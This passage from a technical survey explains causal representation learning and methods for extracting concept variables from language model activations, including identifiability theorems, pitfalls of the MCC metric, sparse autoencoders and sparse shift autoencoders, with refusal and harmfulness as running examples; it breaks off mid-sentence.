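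Paired examples provide a third kind of evidence. Suppose two observations come from the same situation, except that one or a few hidden variables have changed. If the mixing is linear and only one variable changes per pair, the difference between the two vectors points in that variable's direction. In rotated coordinates, the same change would affect several variables, so a method that selects descriptions with few changes will rule out the rotation. A theorem by Brehmer and colleagues, also listed by Ahuja and colleagues, extends the idea to smooth nonlinear mixing and shows that each variable can be recovered up to order and an invertible transformation.

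Such pairs are counterfactual data, because everything else must stay the same, and von Kügelgen and colleagues note that they are hard to obtain. They are easier to produce in text, where a writer can edit one sentence, and some methods for language models rely on sparse shifts of this kind. Joshi and colleagues point out that if every edit that changes a text's sentiment also changes its topic, these methods recover a mixture of the two.

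### One intervention per variable, or two

The strongest guarantees come from interventions on the hidden variables themselves. A soft intervention changes how a variable depends on its parents or changes its noise. A perfect intervention cuts the variable off from its parents and draws its value from a new distribution. A do-intervention sets the variable to a constant.

Squires and colleagues assume that both the causal model and the mixing are linear. In *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing*, Buchholz, Rajendran and colleagues (2023) allow nonlinear mixing but require Gaussian noise. Ahuja and colleagues make almost no assumptions about the hidden variables but restrict the mixing to polynomials. Von Kügelgen and colleagues don't assume a particular formula for either.

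| Theorem | Hidden variables | Mixing function | Interventions | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squires and colleagues | Linear causal model | Linear, one-to-one | One perfect intervention per variable, plus ordinary data | Graph; variables up to order and scale |
| Ahuja and colleagues | Any distribution that fills a region of full dimension | One-to-one polynomial | One do-intervention per variable, plus ordinary data | Variables up to order, shift and scale |
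| Buchholz and colleagues | Linear causal model with Gaussian noise | Any differentiable one-to-one function | One perfect intervention per variable, plus ordinary data | Graph; variables up to order and scale |
| von Kügelgen and colleagues, two variables | Any causal model with smooth, everywhere positive densities | Any smooth invertible function | One perfect intervention per variable, plus ordinary data | Graph; variables up to order and invertible transformation |
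| von Kügelgen and colleagues, any known number | As above | As above | Two different perfect interventions per variable | As above |

None of these theorems requires the experimenter to know which variable an intervention changed, but each intervention must change only one. For more than two variables, von Kügelgen and colleagues' theorem also requires the experimenter to know which two datasets share a target. The ratio of the target's two new densities must always increase or always decrease over the target's range, as it does when the interventions give a Gaussian variable distributions that differ only in their means. Their two-variable theorem instead requires that the original and altered mechanisms are not fine-tuned to each other.

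Both of their theorems assume faithfulness, which means that influences along different paths do not cancel exactly. The earlier example in which z₁ lowers z₃ directly and raises it equally through z₂ violates this assumption. Jiang and Aragam (2023), in *Learning nonparametric latent causal graphs with unknown interventions*, assume neither faithfulness nor a known number of hidden variables. They recover the hidden graph in measurement models, where the observed quantities act as measurements of the hidden ones, using at most one intervention per hidden variable.

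In the linear case, each variable's equation contributes one term to the inverse of the covariance matrix, so an intervention that changes one equation removes its term and adds another. Squires and colleagues show that the resulting change in the inverse has rank 1 if the changed variable has no parents and rank 2 if it has some, where rank is the number of linearly independent rows. In the visible example, the inverse matrix starts with rows (2, −1) and (−1, 1). Raising the variance of z₁ to 4 changes only the first entry, from 2 to 1.25, which is a rank-1 change. Replacing z₂ with independent noise of variance 1 gives rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), a rank-2 change. Linear mixing preserves these ranks, so the experimenter can find the variables without parents, remove their directions and repeat down the graph.

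When the mixing is nonlinear, the proof by von Kügelgen and colleagues compares probability densities. The mixing function distorts the density of x equally in every dataset, so the distortion cancels when one density is divided by another. If two datasets come from different perfect interventions on the same variable, every other part of the model cancels too, so the ratio depends on that variable alone. A second intervention helps because the ratio of one interventional density to the density of ordinary data also depends on the variable's parents.

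One intervention per variable is also the minimum in the worst case. Squires and colleagues prove that with fewer interventions, some models remain indistinguishable even when everything is linear.

Ahuja and colleagues use a do-intervention differently, by looking for a coordinate that stays constant throughout the interventional dataset. A coordinate that mixed in any other hidden variable would vary, so the constant one must be the target. They score recovery by the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which pairs each true variable with a different recovered one and averages the absolute correlations. A perfect score is 1. With six densely connected variables and quadratic mixing, interventions raised the MCC from 0.72 to above 0.99. On images of two balls, where the mixing is not polynomial, one intervention per variable gave only 0.33 to 0.43. Five gave 0.77 to 0.88, and nine gave little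 further improvement. Buchholz and colleagues show that do-interventions are not enough for their more general class of mixing functions.

### What soft interventions leave open

If the interventions are soft, the experimenter recovers much less. Squires and colleagues show that one soft intervention per variable determines only which variables are ancestors of which, provided the interventions change more than just the noise. Buchholz and colleagues extend this to nonlinear mixing, and note that neither the full graph nor the variables are identifiable, even when the mixing is linear.

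Suppose the true graph runs from weapon words to the estimate of harm to the tendency to refuse. Adding a direct arrow from weapon words to the tendency to refuse would not change the ancestor order. Soft interventions that identify only this order therefore cannot show whether the influence passes entirely through the estimate of harm or partly bypasses it, which a test of mediation must establish.

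Interventions that change only the mean or variance of a variable's noise provide even less information. Buchholz and colleagues prove that if all interventions are of this type, any causal graph fits the data. The experimenter could replace the causal variables with their noise terms, as in the spurious ICA solution, and explain each intervention as a change to one independent variable.

### Recovering only the chosen concepts

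A language model may represent far more concepts than anyone could intervene on one by one. Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, aim to recover only the concepts the researcher cares about. They define a concept with value b as the set of hidden vectors z that satisfy

Az = b

where A is a matrix. This set is an affine subspace, a flat surface that need not pass through the origin. The simplest case is an atomic concept, where A has a single row a, and a·z measures how strongly the concept is present. For harmfulness, all requests with the same degree of harm would lie on one such surface, whatever their other properties.

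The method requires a base dataset and further datasets selected for particular concepts, such as a collection of clearly harmful requests. Rajendran and colleagues model selection for an atomic concept as

p_C(z) ∝ p(z) · q(b − a·z)

Here p is the original distribution and q is a symmetric noise distribution, which allows for imprecise selection. Under mild assumptions, the paper proves that n + 2 sufficiently varied datasets are enough for n atomic concepts, so four are enough for two concepts, however many other dimensions z has. The researcher recovers each a·z up to scale and a constant, but learns nothing about z outside the chosen concepts.

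Selection is weaker evidence than intervention. If harmful requests tend to be rude, a collection of harmful requests will also be ruder than average. The theorem can still separate harmfulness from rudeness, because the ratio between the selected and original distributions depends only on harmfulness. But this holds only if people chose the requests for harmfulness alone; if rudeness also influenced their choices, the recovered direction will include some rudeness. And because selection doesn't change one concept while leaving its causes alone, the result doesn't show which concepts influence which.

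Rajendran and colleagues also applied their ideas to Meta's language model LLaMA. They replaced a steering vector for truthfulness with a steering matrix, which improved results on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. This supports the matrix as a steering method but does not test the recovery theorem, because they assumed from the start that the model represents truth linearly and had no true value of the concept to compare with the recovered one.

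### What carries over to a trained network

The theorems concern interventions on the hidden variables z, after which the mixing function produces the observed data x. A developer can set any activation to any value, which is far more control than a biologist has over a cell, but activations are x, not z. If a few concepts produce thousands of activations, most ways of setting those activations do not correspond to any values of the concepts. To change only the estimate of harm, the developer would already need to know which activations represent it, which is what the method was supposed to discover.

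If a direction matched one concept, familiar edits would correspond to different types of intervention. Adding a steering vector shifts the concept by a constant but leaves its dependence on the prompt intact. Ablation sets the concept to a constant, like a do-intervention. Patching in the value from a randomly chosen prompt resembles a perfect intervention, because the new value doesn't depend on the current prompt. Steering would be the least informative of these edits for finding a graph, since Buchholz and colleagues showed that a set of pure shifts is compatible with every graph. An edit affects only what the network computes afterwards, so the developer would have to look for its effects in later layers.

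Since the theorems allow unknown targets, a developer might try many edits without naming the concepts they change. But it is hard to ensure that each edit changes only one concept. Squires and colleagues offer a partial check for the linear case. Their statistical test checks implications of the single-variable assumption, such as a change of rank at most 2 in the inverse covariance matrix. If an edit fails the test, it has probably changed several concepts, or the linear model is wrong. Even if an edit passes, the variable it changed may not have a human meaning.

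Changing the prompt comes closer to intervening on a concept, because the writer works with meanings instead of numbers. But prompts vary only in the ways people write them, so concepts that always change together in the prompts remain mixed. Prompts also vary the concepts in the text, not the network's internal estimates of them. In the invented set of 1,000 requests, a writer could remove the correlation from the data by adding weapon words at random to harmful and harmless requests. The network would still treat those words as evidence of harm, because its weights would not have changed.

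The theorems also assume a smooth one-to-one mixing function, so there cannot be more hidden variables than numbers in the observed vector. Many interpretability researchers suspect that language models represent more concepts in an activation than it has dimensions, which is possible because only a few concepts are active at once. If they are right, no such function exists for the full set of concepts, and the theorems could apply at most to a subset.

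### A physical test with known answers

Most researchers test recovery methods on synthetic data that satisfy the methods' assumptions. Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, used a physical device instead. Their light tunnel has a lamp with red, green and blue brightness controls, two rotating polarisers, a camera and several sensors. The three brightness settings and two polariser angles are the hidden variables, and the images and sensor readings are the observations. Because the experimenters chose the settings, they could compare what a method recovered with the actual values.

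They tested three methods. One was the contrastive method of Buchholz and colleagues, which trains a network to tell interventional data from ordinary data. For this method, they drew the settings from a linear Gaussian causal model and intervened on each one, producing 10,000 images for each of six conditions. They then repeated the test on synthetic images from a noise-free simulator of the tunnel.

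| Contrastive method | MCC (higher is better) | Errors in the graph (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Real images | 0.285 | 7.6 |
| Simulated images | 0.891 | 2.0 |

On the real images, five runs from different random starting points produced very different graphs. Gamella and colleagues attribute the failure mainly to noise in the real images, since the inputs were the same in both cases. Buchholz and colleagues say their theory can handle noise that is added independently of the hidden variables. But in the tunnel, the strength of the noise depends on the polarisers, so this extension doesn't cover it.

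The second method looks for the hidden variables that two kinds of observation share. It recovered the lamp colours from the images and light sensors, even though those sensors did not meet its assumptions. It failed to recover the polariser angles from the images and angle sensors, although the angle readings were almost exact copies of the true angles. The third method, CITRIS, uses data over time and a record of each intervention. Each variable it recovered should have matched one setting, but on average the matches explained only 9.2% of the variance on real data and 12.0% on simulated data. Both methods did about as badly on simulated data as on real data, so noise cannot be the main explanation. Gamella and colleagues suspect that training problems contributed.

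The polariser angles are hard to recover. The image's brightness depends on the difference between the two angles, and only reflections near the edge reveal each angle separately. Gamella and colleagues revised their paper to clarify that different settings do produce different images. More convincingly, a network of the same design recovered the angles when they trained it on the correct answers, so the method failed to extract information that was in the images.

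The experiment tested only the assumptions about mixing, because the researchers had themselves created the causal relations between the settings, and it covered only one implementation of each approach. Still, the tunnel has five variables, known interventions and simple physics, advantages that a language model lacks. The theorems assume unlimited data and perfect training, so the results do not contradict them, but they do show that a theorem is weak evidence that a particular trained method has found the right variables.

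### When a high recovery score is misleading

Researchers still commonly use the MCC to judge recovery, for example in *CausalVerse* (2025), a benchmark of realistic simulations, and in two papers from autumn 2026, *Identifiable World Models from Pretrained Diffusion Representations* and *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure*. In *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026), Joshi, Saulus and colleagues examined when such scores can be trusted. They built artificial encoders whose quality they knew exactly, so any misleading score had to come from the metric and not from poor training.

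The first problem is that correlation between the true variables inflates the MCC. Suppose a method returns 2z₁ + z₂ and z₁ + 2z₂ instead of z₁ and z₂. If the true variables have equal variance and are independent, the MCC is 0.89. If their correlation is 0.9, the same mixing gives an MCC of 0.99. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues prove that the score of a mixed representation approaches 1 as the correlation does. Causally connected variables are usually correlated, so the MCC tends to be too high in the cases that causal representation learning is meant to handle.

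A low score can be misleading too. The MCC matches each true variable to a single recovered one, so it penalises a method that spreads a concept over several features. In one test, the score fell from about 0.85 to 0.65 as the number of features per concept grew, although the features together still determined every concept. The score can also be too high when a method returns fewer variables than there are true ones, because the version used in these tests scores only the matched pairs. It gave a perfect 1.0 to an encoder that kept one variable and lost all the others.

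The MCC can also be high for noise, because among many random features, some will correlate with the true variables by chance. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues report an MCC of 0.83 for a pure-noise representation with half as many features as samples. They advise against trusting the metric when the ratio of features to samples is above roughly 0.1, and warn that studies of language models routinely exceed this threshold.

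That warning needs a correction, because their own formula does not depend on the ratio alone. With m features and n samples, the expected score for noise is roughly

√(2 log m / n)

With 4,096 features and 8,192 samples, the ratio is again one half, but the formula gives only about 0.05. With 300 samples, it gives about 0.24. The score of 0.83 can therefore only come from a very small sample, and a language model study with a few hundred samples would face a smaller but still noticeable distortion. Reporting a random encoder's score alongside the real one, as they advise, avoids the need for a fixed threshold.

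A common alternative is R², the share of variance in the true variables that a simple model can predict from the recovered ones. It stayed close to zero for noise and was not affected by correlation. But linear R² is also perfect for any invertible linear mixture of the true variables, so it cannot show that a method has separated harmfulness from the tendency to refuse.

These findings also weaken the contrastive method's good result on simulated images of the light tunnel. The method's MCC of 0.891 is about what the two-to-one mixture above would score with independent variables, and the tunnel's settings were correlated. Researchers can compute an MCC for a language model's activations only if they have true values for the concepts, which they usually have only in synthetic tests.

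## Extracting concept variables from activations

Building a concept graph requires variables to connect. Labels for a concept can be used to train a classifier that reads it from activations, and a proposed algorithm can be used to train an alignment map that matches activations to it. The three methods in this section require neither labels nor a proposed algorithm. Sparse autoencoders learn a set of features so that a few of them can reconstruct each activation. Sparse shift autoencoders do the same for the difference between two activations. The third method looks for causal differentiating concepts, which are the features that must change for the model to behave differently.

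### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) turns an activation h into a list of feature values f, then rebuilds the activation from that list:

f = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

The function σ sets most feature values to zero and keeps the rest positive. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction in activation space, and the feature's value is the amount of that direction to add. The full set of directions is the dictionary, which usually contains many more features than the activation has dimensions. Training minimises

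‖h − ĥ‖² + λ S(f)

The first term is the reconstruction error. S(f) is a penalty that grows with the number or size of the active features, and λ sets its weight. Instead of this penalty, TopK SAEs keep only the k largest values. Either way, training requires only activations from ordinary text.

A low loss does not show that a sparse autoencoder's features are the variables the model uses. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) imagine a network that represents three colours and three shapes. Any coloured shape can be reconstructed from two features in a dictionary of six (one for each colour and each shape), or from a single feature in a dictionary of nine (one for each combination).

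Suppose the colour and shape directions are perpendicular and have length 1, so a blue square is a vector of length √2. The six-feature dictionary reconstructs it with two values of 1, which sum to 2. The nine-feature dictionary uses one value of about 1.41. Both reconstructions are perfect, so if the penalty is the sum of the values, the nine-feature dictionary has the lower loss, even though the network represents six features.

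Because the larger dictionary has no feature for colour, an experimenter intervening to turn a blue square red would have to switch one feature off and another on. Similarly, an SAE might have separate features for harmful requests about weapons and harmful requests about drugs, but none for harmfulness. A developer who restored only the weapons feature would restore only part of the estimate of harm.

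### How dictionaries change with size and random seed

Leask and colleagues trained SAEs of eight sizes on one layer of GPT-2. They matched two features if the cosine similarity of their directions was above 0.7, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Of the 1,536 features in one SAE, 657 (43%) had no match in an SAE with 768 features. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest counterparts in the smaller SAE had a similarity of only about 0.3. Adding the unmatched features to the smaller SAE cut its reconstruction error by almost 10%, so they carried information it had missed.

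Larger dictionaries are more complete, but they also contain more combined features. To show this, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the directions in a dictionary of 49,152 features. It split a feature for Albert Einstein into pieces including ones for scientists, famous people and Germany. When they gave GPT-4o-mini descriptions of a feature's pieces, it picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, against 20% for guessing. However, the pieces explained only 55% of the variance in the directions. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size is correct and advise researchers to try several for their task.

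Even at a fixed size, retraining with a different random seed can give different features. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on the same GPT-2 activations in the same order, changing only the starting weights. For each feature in one run, they counted how many other runs contained a match, again with a threshold of 0.7. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. They also compared other types of SAE, including JumpReLU, which learns a separate activation threshold for each feature.

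| SAE type | Active features per token | Variance explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on the sum of values | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The most stable type also rebuilt the activations least accurately. Even after training on ten billion tokens, about 8% of TopK features were still unstable. Leask and colleagues also used a penalty, and its stability may explain why they found matches for 94% of features between dictionaries of the same size.

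Dictionary width also affects how well features match between seeds. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports that the match rate fell from 91.8% in a dictionary of 512 features to 87.0% at 4,096 and 54.5% at 32,768. Width may not be the only cause, because the largest dictionary also allowed 64 active features instead of 32, and Gerasimov and colleagues found that TopK dictionaries become less stable as this number rises.

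These match rates are based on a lenient criterion. When two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.7, only about half of each one's squared length (0.7² = 0.49) lies along the other. Two features can therefore count as the same even though the rest of each points in a different direction, which could matter a great deal when they are used for steering.

Gerasimov and colleagues argue that much of the instability comes from SAEs describing the same region of activation space in different ways. They built artificial data from 100 directions in 32 dimensions, 20 of them confined to a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 in nearly every run, but features for the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The plane was recoverable, but not the individual directions within it.

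In GPT-2, the unstable features from different runs also occupied much the same region. But by one measure of dimension they spread over about 60% of the activation space, so the region is far too large to treat as one concept variable. Gerasimov and colleagues note that their artificial example shows how instability can arise, but doesn't prove that all instability arises this way.

They also found that unstable features contribute little on average. These features are active less often than stable ones, so the researchers removed four times as many of them to make the comparison fair. Removing them still affected next-word prediction much less than removing stable features did. This is reassuring about the SAE as a whole but less so about refusal, because dangerous requests are rare in ordinary web text and a feature that matters only for them would barely affect the average.

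### Readable features in untrained networks

Researchers usually name an SAE feature from the text that activates it, or ask a language model to do so. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether a good description shows that the feature reflects something the network learned. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on the same models with random weights. A language model described each sampled feature, then used the description to judge whether highlighted words had activated it.

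In many settings, the scores for random networks were close to those for trained ones, especially in the larger models. Scores fell to about chance only in a control where every occurrence of a word entered the network as new random noise. A random network still responds consistently to the same word, so an SAE can find a feature for that word and a language model can describe it accurately, even though the feature comes from the text and not from anything the network learned.

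Heap and colleagues found that features in random networks tended to respond to one or a few particular words at every depth, while features in trained networks became less tied to particular words in later layers. Agreement between seeds also distinguishes trained networks from random ones. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a random GPT-2, most of the stable features disappeared, although automatic descriptions could still score well.

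### Sparse shift autoencoders

Standard SAEs have no general guarantee of recovering a model's concepts. Classical results on sparse coding do guarantee a unique dictionary under certain conditions, such as when its directions are nearly perpendicular. In *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025) doubt that concepts in language models meet such conditions, and they make assumptions about the data instead.

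Their method uses pairs of texts that differ in some concepts but not all. In one of their examples, a pretty pink matte frame becomes an ugly grey metallic one, while the shape and the type of object stay the same. Nobody has to label which concepts changed. If activations are a linear function of the concepts, h = Ac, then the difference between the two activations is

δh = A δc

Any concept that is the same in both texts cancels out, so only the concepts that vary within pairs need to fit in the available dimensions. This partly avoids the problem that a model may represent more concepts than an activation has dimensions.

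A sparse shift autoencoder has an encoder r, which turns δh into estimated concept changes, and a decoder q, which turns those back into a difference of activations. Both are linear apart from a constant. Training minimises the average of

‖δh − q(r(δh))‖²

while keeping the average number of nonzero values in r(δh) at or below a limit β. In practice, Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues limit the sum of the absolute values, because a count is hard to optimise. Each column of the decoder is then a candidate steering vector for one concept.

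Their guarantee rests on four assumptions:

- Activations are a linear function of the concepts.
- The concepts that vary within pairs have linearly independent directions, so there can't be more of them than dimensions.
- The changes in the data, taken together, cover every direction in the space of varying concepts.
- For any two varying concepts, each changes in some pair where the other does not, and the sizes of simultaneous changes are not locked in a fixed relation.

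Under the first three assumptions, perfect reconstruction recovers the concept changes up to an invertible linear mixing. If β equals the true average number of changes per pair, the fourth assumption and the limit on nonzero values together remove the mixing, leaving only order and scale unknown.

Suppose the concepts are harmfulness and rudeness, and a third of the pairs change only harmfulness, a third only rudeness, and a third both. Describing these changes with the true variables takes an average of (1 + 1 + 2)/3, or about 1.33, nonzero values per pair. Describing them with the sum and difference of the two variables takes 2, because a change to either concept alters both the sum and the difference. A limit of 1.33 therefore rules out the mixed description.

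If every pair changes both concepts, this advantage disappears because both descriptions need two values. If the change in rudeness is also always the same multiple of the change in harmfulness, one combined feature can describe every pair, and the limit favours merging the two concepts. More pairs of the same kind would not help separate them.

The pairs must also include some that change each concept without the other. Suppose that some pairs change harmfulness alone and others change both harmfulness and rudeness, but none changes rudeness alone. Replacing harmfulness with the sum of harmfulness and rudeness then requires no more nonzero values, so the method cannot choose between the two descriptions. In the one that uses the sum, the steering vector for rudeness raises rudeness and lowers harmfulness.

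### Why linked variables are hard to separate

The fourth assumption is a particular problem for influence chains, because a cause and its effect tend to change together. Suppose that one layer holds both the estimate of harm and the tendency to refuse, and that the tendency rises by 2 whenever the estimate rises by 1. In half of the pairs, the estimate rises, so both variables change. In the other half, only the tendency to refuse changes. Describing these changes with the true variables takes 1.5 nonzero values per pair on average.

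If we replace the tendency to refuse with the part of it that the estimate of harm does not explain, each pair changes only one variable, and the average falls to 1. This description is sparser but wrong. Its steering vector for harm raises the estimate by 1 and the tendency to refuse by 2, so a developer who used it would push the model directly towards refusal while believing they had changed only its estimate of harm. As in the spurious ICA solution, an independent remainder has replaced a causal variable.

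A developer can reduce this risk by including prompts that change one variable without changing the other, such as jailbreaks that stop the model from refusing a request it still represents as harmful. They can also extract the two variables at different token positions, since Zhao and colleagues found harmfulness and refusal encoded at different positions in the prompt.

Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues compared their method with Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs, on activations from the final layer of Gemma-2-2B. They also included a linear classifier trained on the concept labels. The scores are MCCs.

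| Data | Sparse shift autoencoder | Gemma Scope SAE | Classifier with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words in English and French | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Words in English and either French or German | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |

The method's clearest advantage is on the French and German word pairs, whose concepts are correlated by design. On refusal, the difference of 0.01 is well within the variation between runs, and the classifier did much better than either method. On the smaller model, Pythia-70M, the ordinary SAE scored higher on sycophancy, at 0.49 against 0.43. Only one concept varies in the English and French test and in TruthfulQA, so their scores measure how well some feature tracks that concept, not whether the method can separate two concepts.

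The experiments also go beyond the theorem, which assumes one feature per varying concept. The number of varying concepts in real text is unknown, so Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues used as many features as the activation has dimensions. When they increased the number of features past the number of concepts, steering became more accurate even though the MCC, which measures how well features match the labelled variables one to one, fell substantially.

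One suggestion is to form pairs by sampling any two prompts from a dataset, without special preparation. This makes data easy to collect, but two unrelated texts can differ in subject, tone, length and much else. As more concepts vary across the dataset, it becomes harder to satisfy the assumption that they all have linearly independent directions. Controlled edits are safer for a claim about a few named concepts.

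### Causal differentiating concepts

*Causal Differentiating Concepts* (Goyal, Daumé and colleagues, 2025) uses the model's behaviour to decide which concepts to extract. Its main example is a model that reads a short biography and answers whether the person earns a six-figure salary. Suppose the model usually answers yes for lawyers and doctors, usually answers no for painters and teachers, and answers yes for accountants and lecturers more often if they are men. The biographies then fall into four classes according to the probability of a yes: high-income occupations, men in medium-income occupations, women in medium-income occupations, and low-income occupations.

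Occupation and gender explain these classes. A concept differentiates two classes if swapping its value can move an example from one to the other and swapping the value of any other single concept cannot. Gender differentiates the two medium-income classes, because changing a biography's gender from man to woman moves it from one to the other, while swapping occupation levels between biographies in the two classes does not change their class. Occupation differentiates the high-income and low-income classes.

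The method makes two assumptions. The first is that the concepts c determine the probability of each behaviour class k through a linear score:

p(class k | c) ∝ exp(w_k · c)

The second is that every concept differentiates at least one pair of classes on its own. Refusal could easily violate this. If a model refuses only when a request is both harmful and plainly worded, changing either the harm or the wording can turn a refusal into compliance. Neither concept alone differentiates refusal from compliance, so the researcher would need to divide behaviour into finer classes.

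Training works as follows:

1. Record the final-layer activation and the behaviour class for each prompt. Researchers can form the classes by grouping the model's answer probabilities, without labelling any concepts.
2. Train an encoder to compress each activation into a few features, and a linear classifier to predict the behaviour class from them.
3. For each pair of classes, choose a shift that changes only one feature.
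4. Take an example from one class, add the shift to its features, and find the closest match among several examples from the other class. Train the encoder to reduce the remaining distance.
5. Require the shifts for all pairs of classes, taken together, to use every feature.

In symbols, step 4 minimises over the sampled examples j

‖f(x_j) − f(x) − δ‖²

where x comes from one class, x_j from the other, f gives the features and δ is the one-feature shift. Two biographies that happen to differ only in gender can thus serve as an approximate counterfactual pair, although nobody wrote them as one.

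Goyal and colleagues prove that the classifier in step 2 identifies the concepts up to an invertible linear mixing and a constant, if there are more classes than concepts. They then argue that the one-feature shifts remove the mixing, leaving only order and scale. This argument requires that no other single change would have the same effect, but the training objective only encourages the encoder to find some pair that fits a one-feature shift. If the concepts vary continuously, a description that still mixes them may also contain such pairs.

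### Tests on income and refusal

Goyal and colleagues tested the method on 20,000 real biographies with known genders and occupations. They simulated the behaviour from gender and occupation so that it satisfied their assumptions, rather than using a language model's own answers about income. They then tried to recover the two concepts from language models' activations. The figures here come from the review manuscript. In the table, disentanglement measures whether each feature captures at most one concept, and informativeness measures how much information the features together contain about the concepts.

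| Method on Llama-3.1-8B | MCC | Disentanglement | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding activations only | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.49 |
| Rebuilding and predicting the class | 0.54 | 0.05 | 0.84 |
| Full method | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.56 |

The one-feature shifts clearly helped, including on Qwen-7B, where the MCC rose only from 0.69 to 0.79 but disentanglement rose from 0.06 to 0.80. The results show that gender and occupation can be recovered from the activations when the behaviour depends on them in the assumed way. The test did not use Llama's judgements, so it does not establish that Llama uses either concept to judge income.

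The comparison with the SAE is less direct than it appears from the scores. The SAE had about 32,000 features and was trained without the behaviour classes. The scores in the table match those for its two most predictive features, which could easily miss a concept spread over many features. All the features together had an average informativeness of 0.95 across layers. When Goyal and colleagues used the true labels to choose the best feature for each concept, the SAE's disentanglement rose to as much as 0.76, still below 0.86.

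They also used the true concepts to tune their method, choosing the settings that gave the best disentanglement on validation data. A developer without concept labels could not do this, so 0.81 is probably optimistic for a new problem.

To study refusal, Goyal and colleagues used 500 harmful prompts, 500 harmless ones and 500 that sound harmful but are not. They divided the prompts into three classes by Llama's probability of refusing and extracted two features. In a plot, the three kinds of prompt lined up with the axes, and the researchers interpreted one feature as harmfulness and the other as topic.

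There is no ground truth for this case. The researchers also fixed the number of features at two and required the shifts to use both, so the method would have returned two features even if refusal depended on one concept or five. The plot is a reasonable source of hypotheses about refusal, but the names on its axes still need testing.

### Choosing a method for a given claim

| Method | Data it needs | What it recovers if its assumptions hold | How failure may show |
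|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | Activations from ordinary text | No general guarantee | Features change with dictionary size or seed |
| Sparse shift autoencoder | Pairs of texts that differ in some concepts | Concepts that vary within pairs, up to order and scale | One feature responds to edits of two different concepts |
| Causal differentiating concepts | Prompts grouped by the model's behaviour | Concepts that separate the groups, up to order and scale | Concepts change when the researcher changes the groups or number of features |

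A sparse autoencoder is most useful when the developer does not yet know which concepts an intervention might affect. It can provide a very wide range of candidates, which the developer can then test with other methods. A sparse shift autoencoder suits a claim about named concepts that a writer can vary separately. If reliable labels are available, though, a simple classifier is a strong alternative, as the refusal scores show. Its direction is not guaranteed to be separate from other concepts either, so it needs the same checks.

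Causal differentiating concepts are well suited to finding which variables separate one behaviour from another. They are riskier for testing whether a steering vector increases refusals by changing the model's estimate of harm, because training selects the features using refusal. A vector that directly promotes refusal words could also change those features. The developer should at least form the groups from a different behaviour, such as the model's answers when asked whether a request could cause harm.

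The choice of layer also matters. Goyal and colleagues used the final layer, and Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues used it for their main experiments, partly because the theoretical support for linear concepts is strongest there. But a variable found in the final layer cannot influence a later variable in the same forward pass, because after that layer the model only converts the activation into scores for the next token. A developer who wants to study a chain therefore has to extract its earlier links from earlier layers and check them again.

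### Checks before drawing an arrow

With any method, developers can train several times from different seeds and discard features that do not recur. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) uses a strict version of this test for SAEs, in which two features match only if both their encoder and decoder directions agree. Both directions matter for a causal graph, because the encoder determines the feature's measured value and the decoder determines what an intervention on it adds to the activation. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues use agreement between seeds to choose settings such as β without labels. However, even a feature that recurs in every run may merge two concepts if they always change together in the data.

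Comparing the model with a randomly initialised network can show whether a feature depends on training. To check whether a feature merges several concepts, the developer needs new pairs of prompts that change one concept at a time, including pairs that keep harmfulness fixed while changing the wording, topic or likelihood of refusal. The feature for harmfulness should change with harmfulness and stay nearly constant otherwise.

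The developer should also intervene on each feature and measure what changes, because a feature can track a concept without affecting the output. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) divides the effect of a small intervention along a direction into three factors, which it calls causal capacity, concept responsiveness and concept alignment. A weak effect therefore does not by itself show that the direction represents the wrong concept. The paper measures effects at five depths, from about 20% to 95% of the way through the model, because influence can change between layers.

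The part of the activations that the features don't reconstruct also needs checking. The TopK SAEs that Gerasimov and colleagues trained left about 11% of the variance unexplained. If a steering vector acts partly through that remainder, a graph of the extracted features will omit that causal path. The developer can test this by applying only the part of the vector that the features capture, then only the rest, and comparing the changes in refusals.

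Finally, fragments of one concept can produce misleading relationships. In the example of three colours and three shapes, suppose that all nine combinations are equally common. Colour and shape are then independent, so no arrow should connect them. But no object is both a blue square and a red square, so the on-off features for these two combinations have a correlation of −0.125. A method that infers causal arrows from correlations could connect the two features, although neither affects the other.

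## Learning a graph from how activations vary together

A developer who has extracted features can record their values over many prompts and fit a directed graph to the data. Statisticians call this structure learning and developed methods for it using variables that researchers can measure directly, such as protein levels in cells. Others have since applied the methods to features from language models.

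A typical method assumes a linear structural causal model, in which each feature is a weighted sum of the others plus noise:

x_j = Σ_i w_ij x_i + noise_j

A nonzero weight w_ij is an arrow from feature i to feature j. Zheng, Aragam and colleagues (2018), in *DAGs with NO TEARS*, choose the matrix of weights W by minimising

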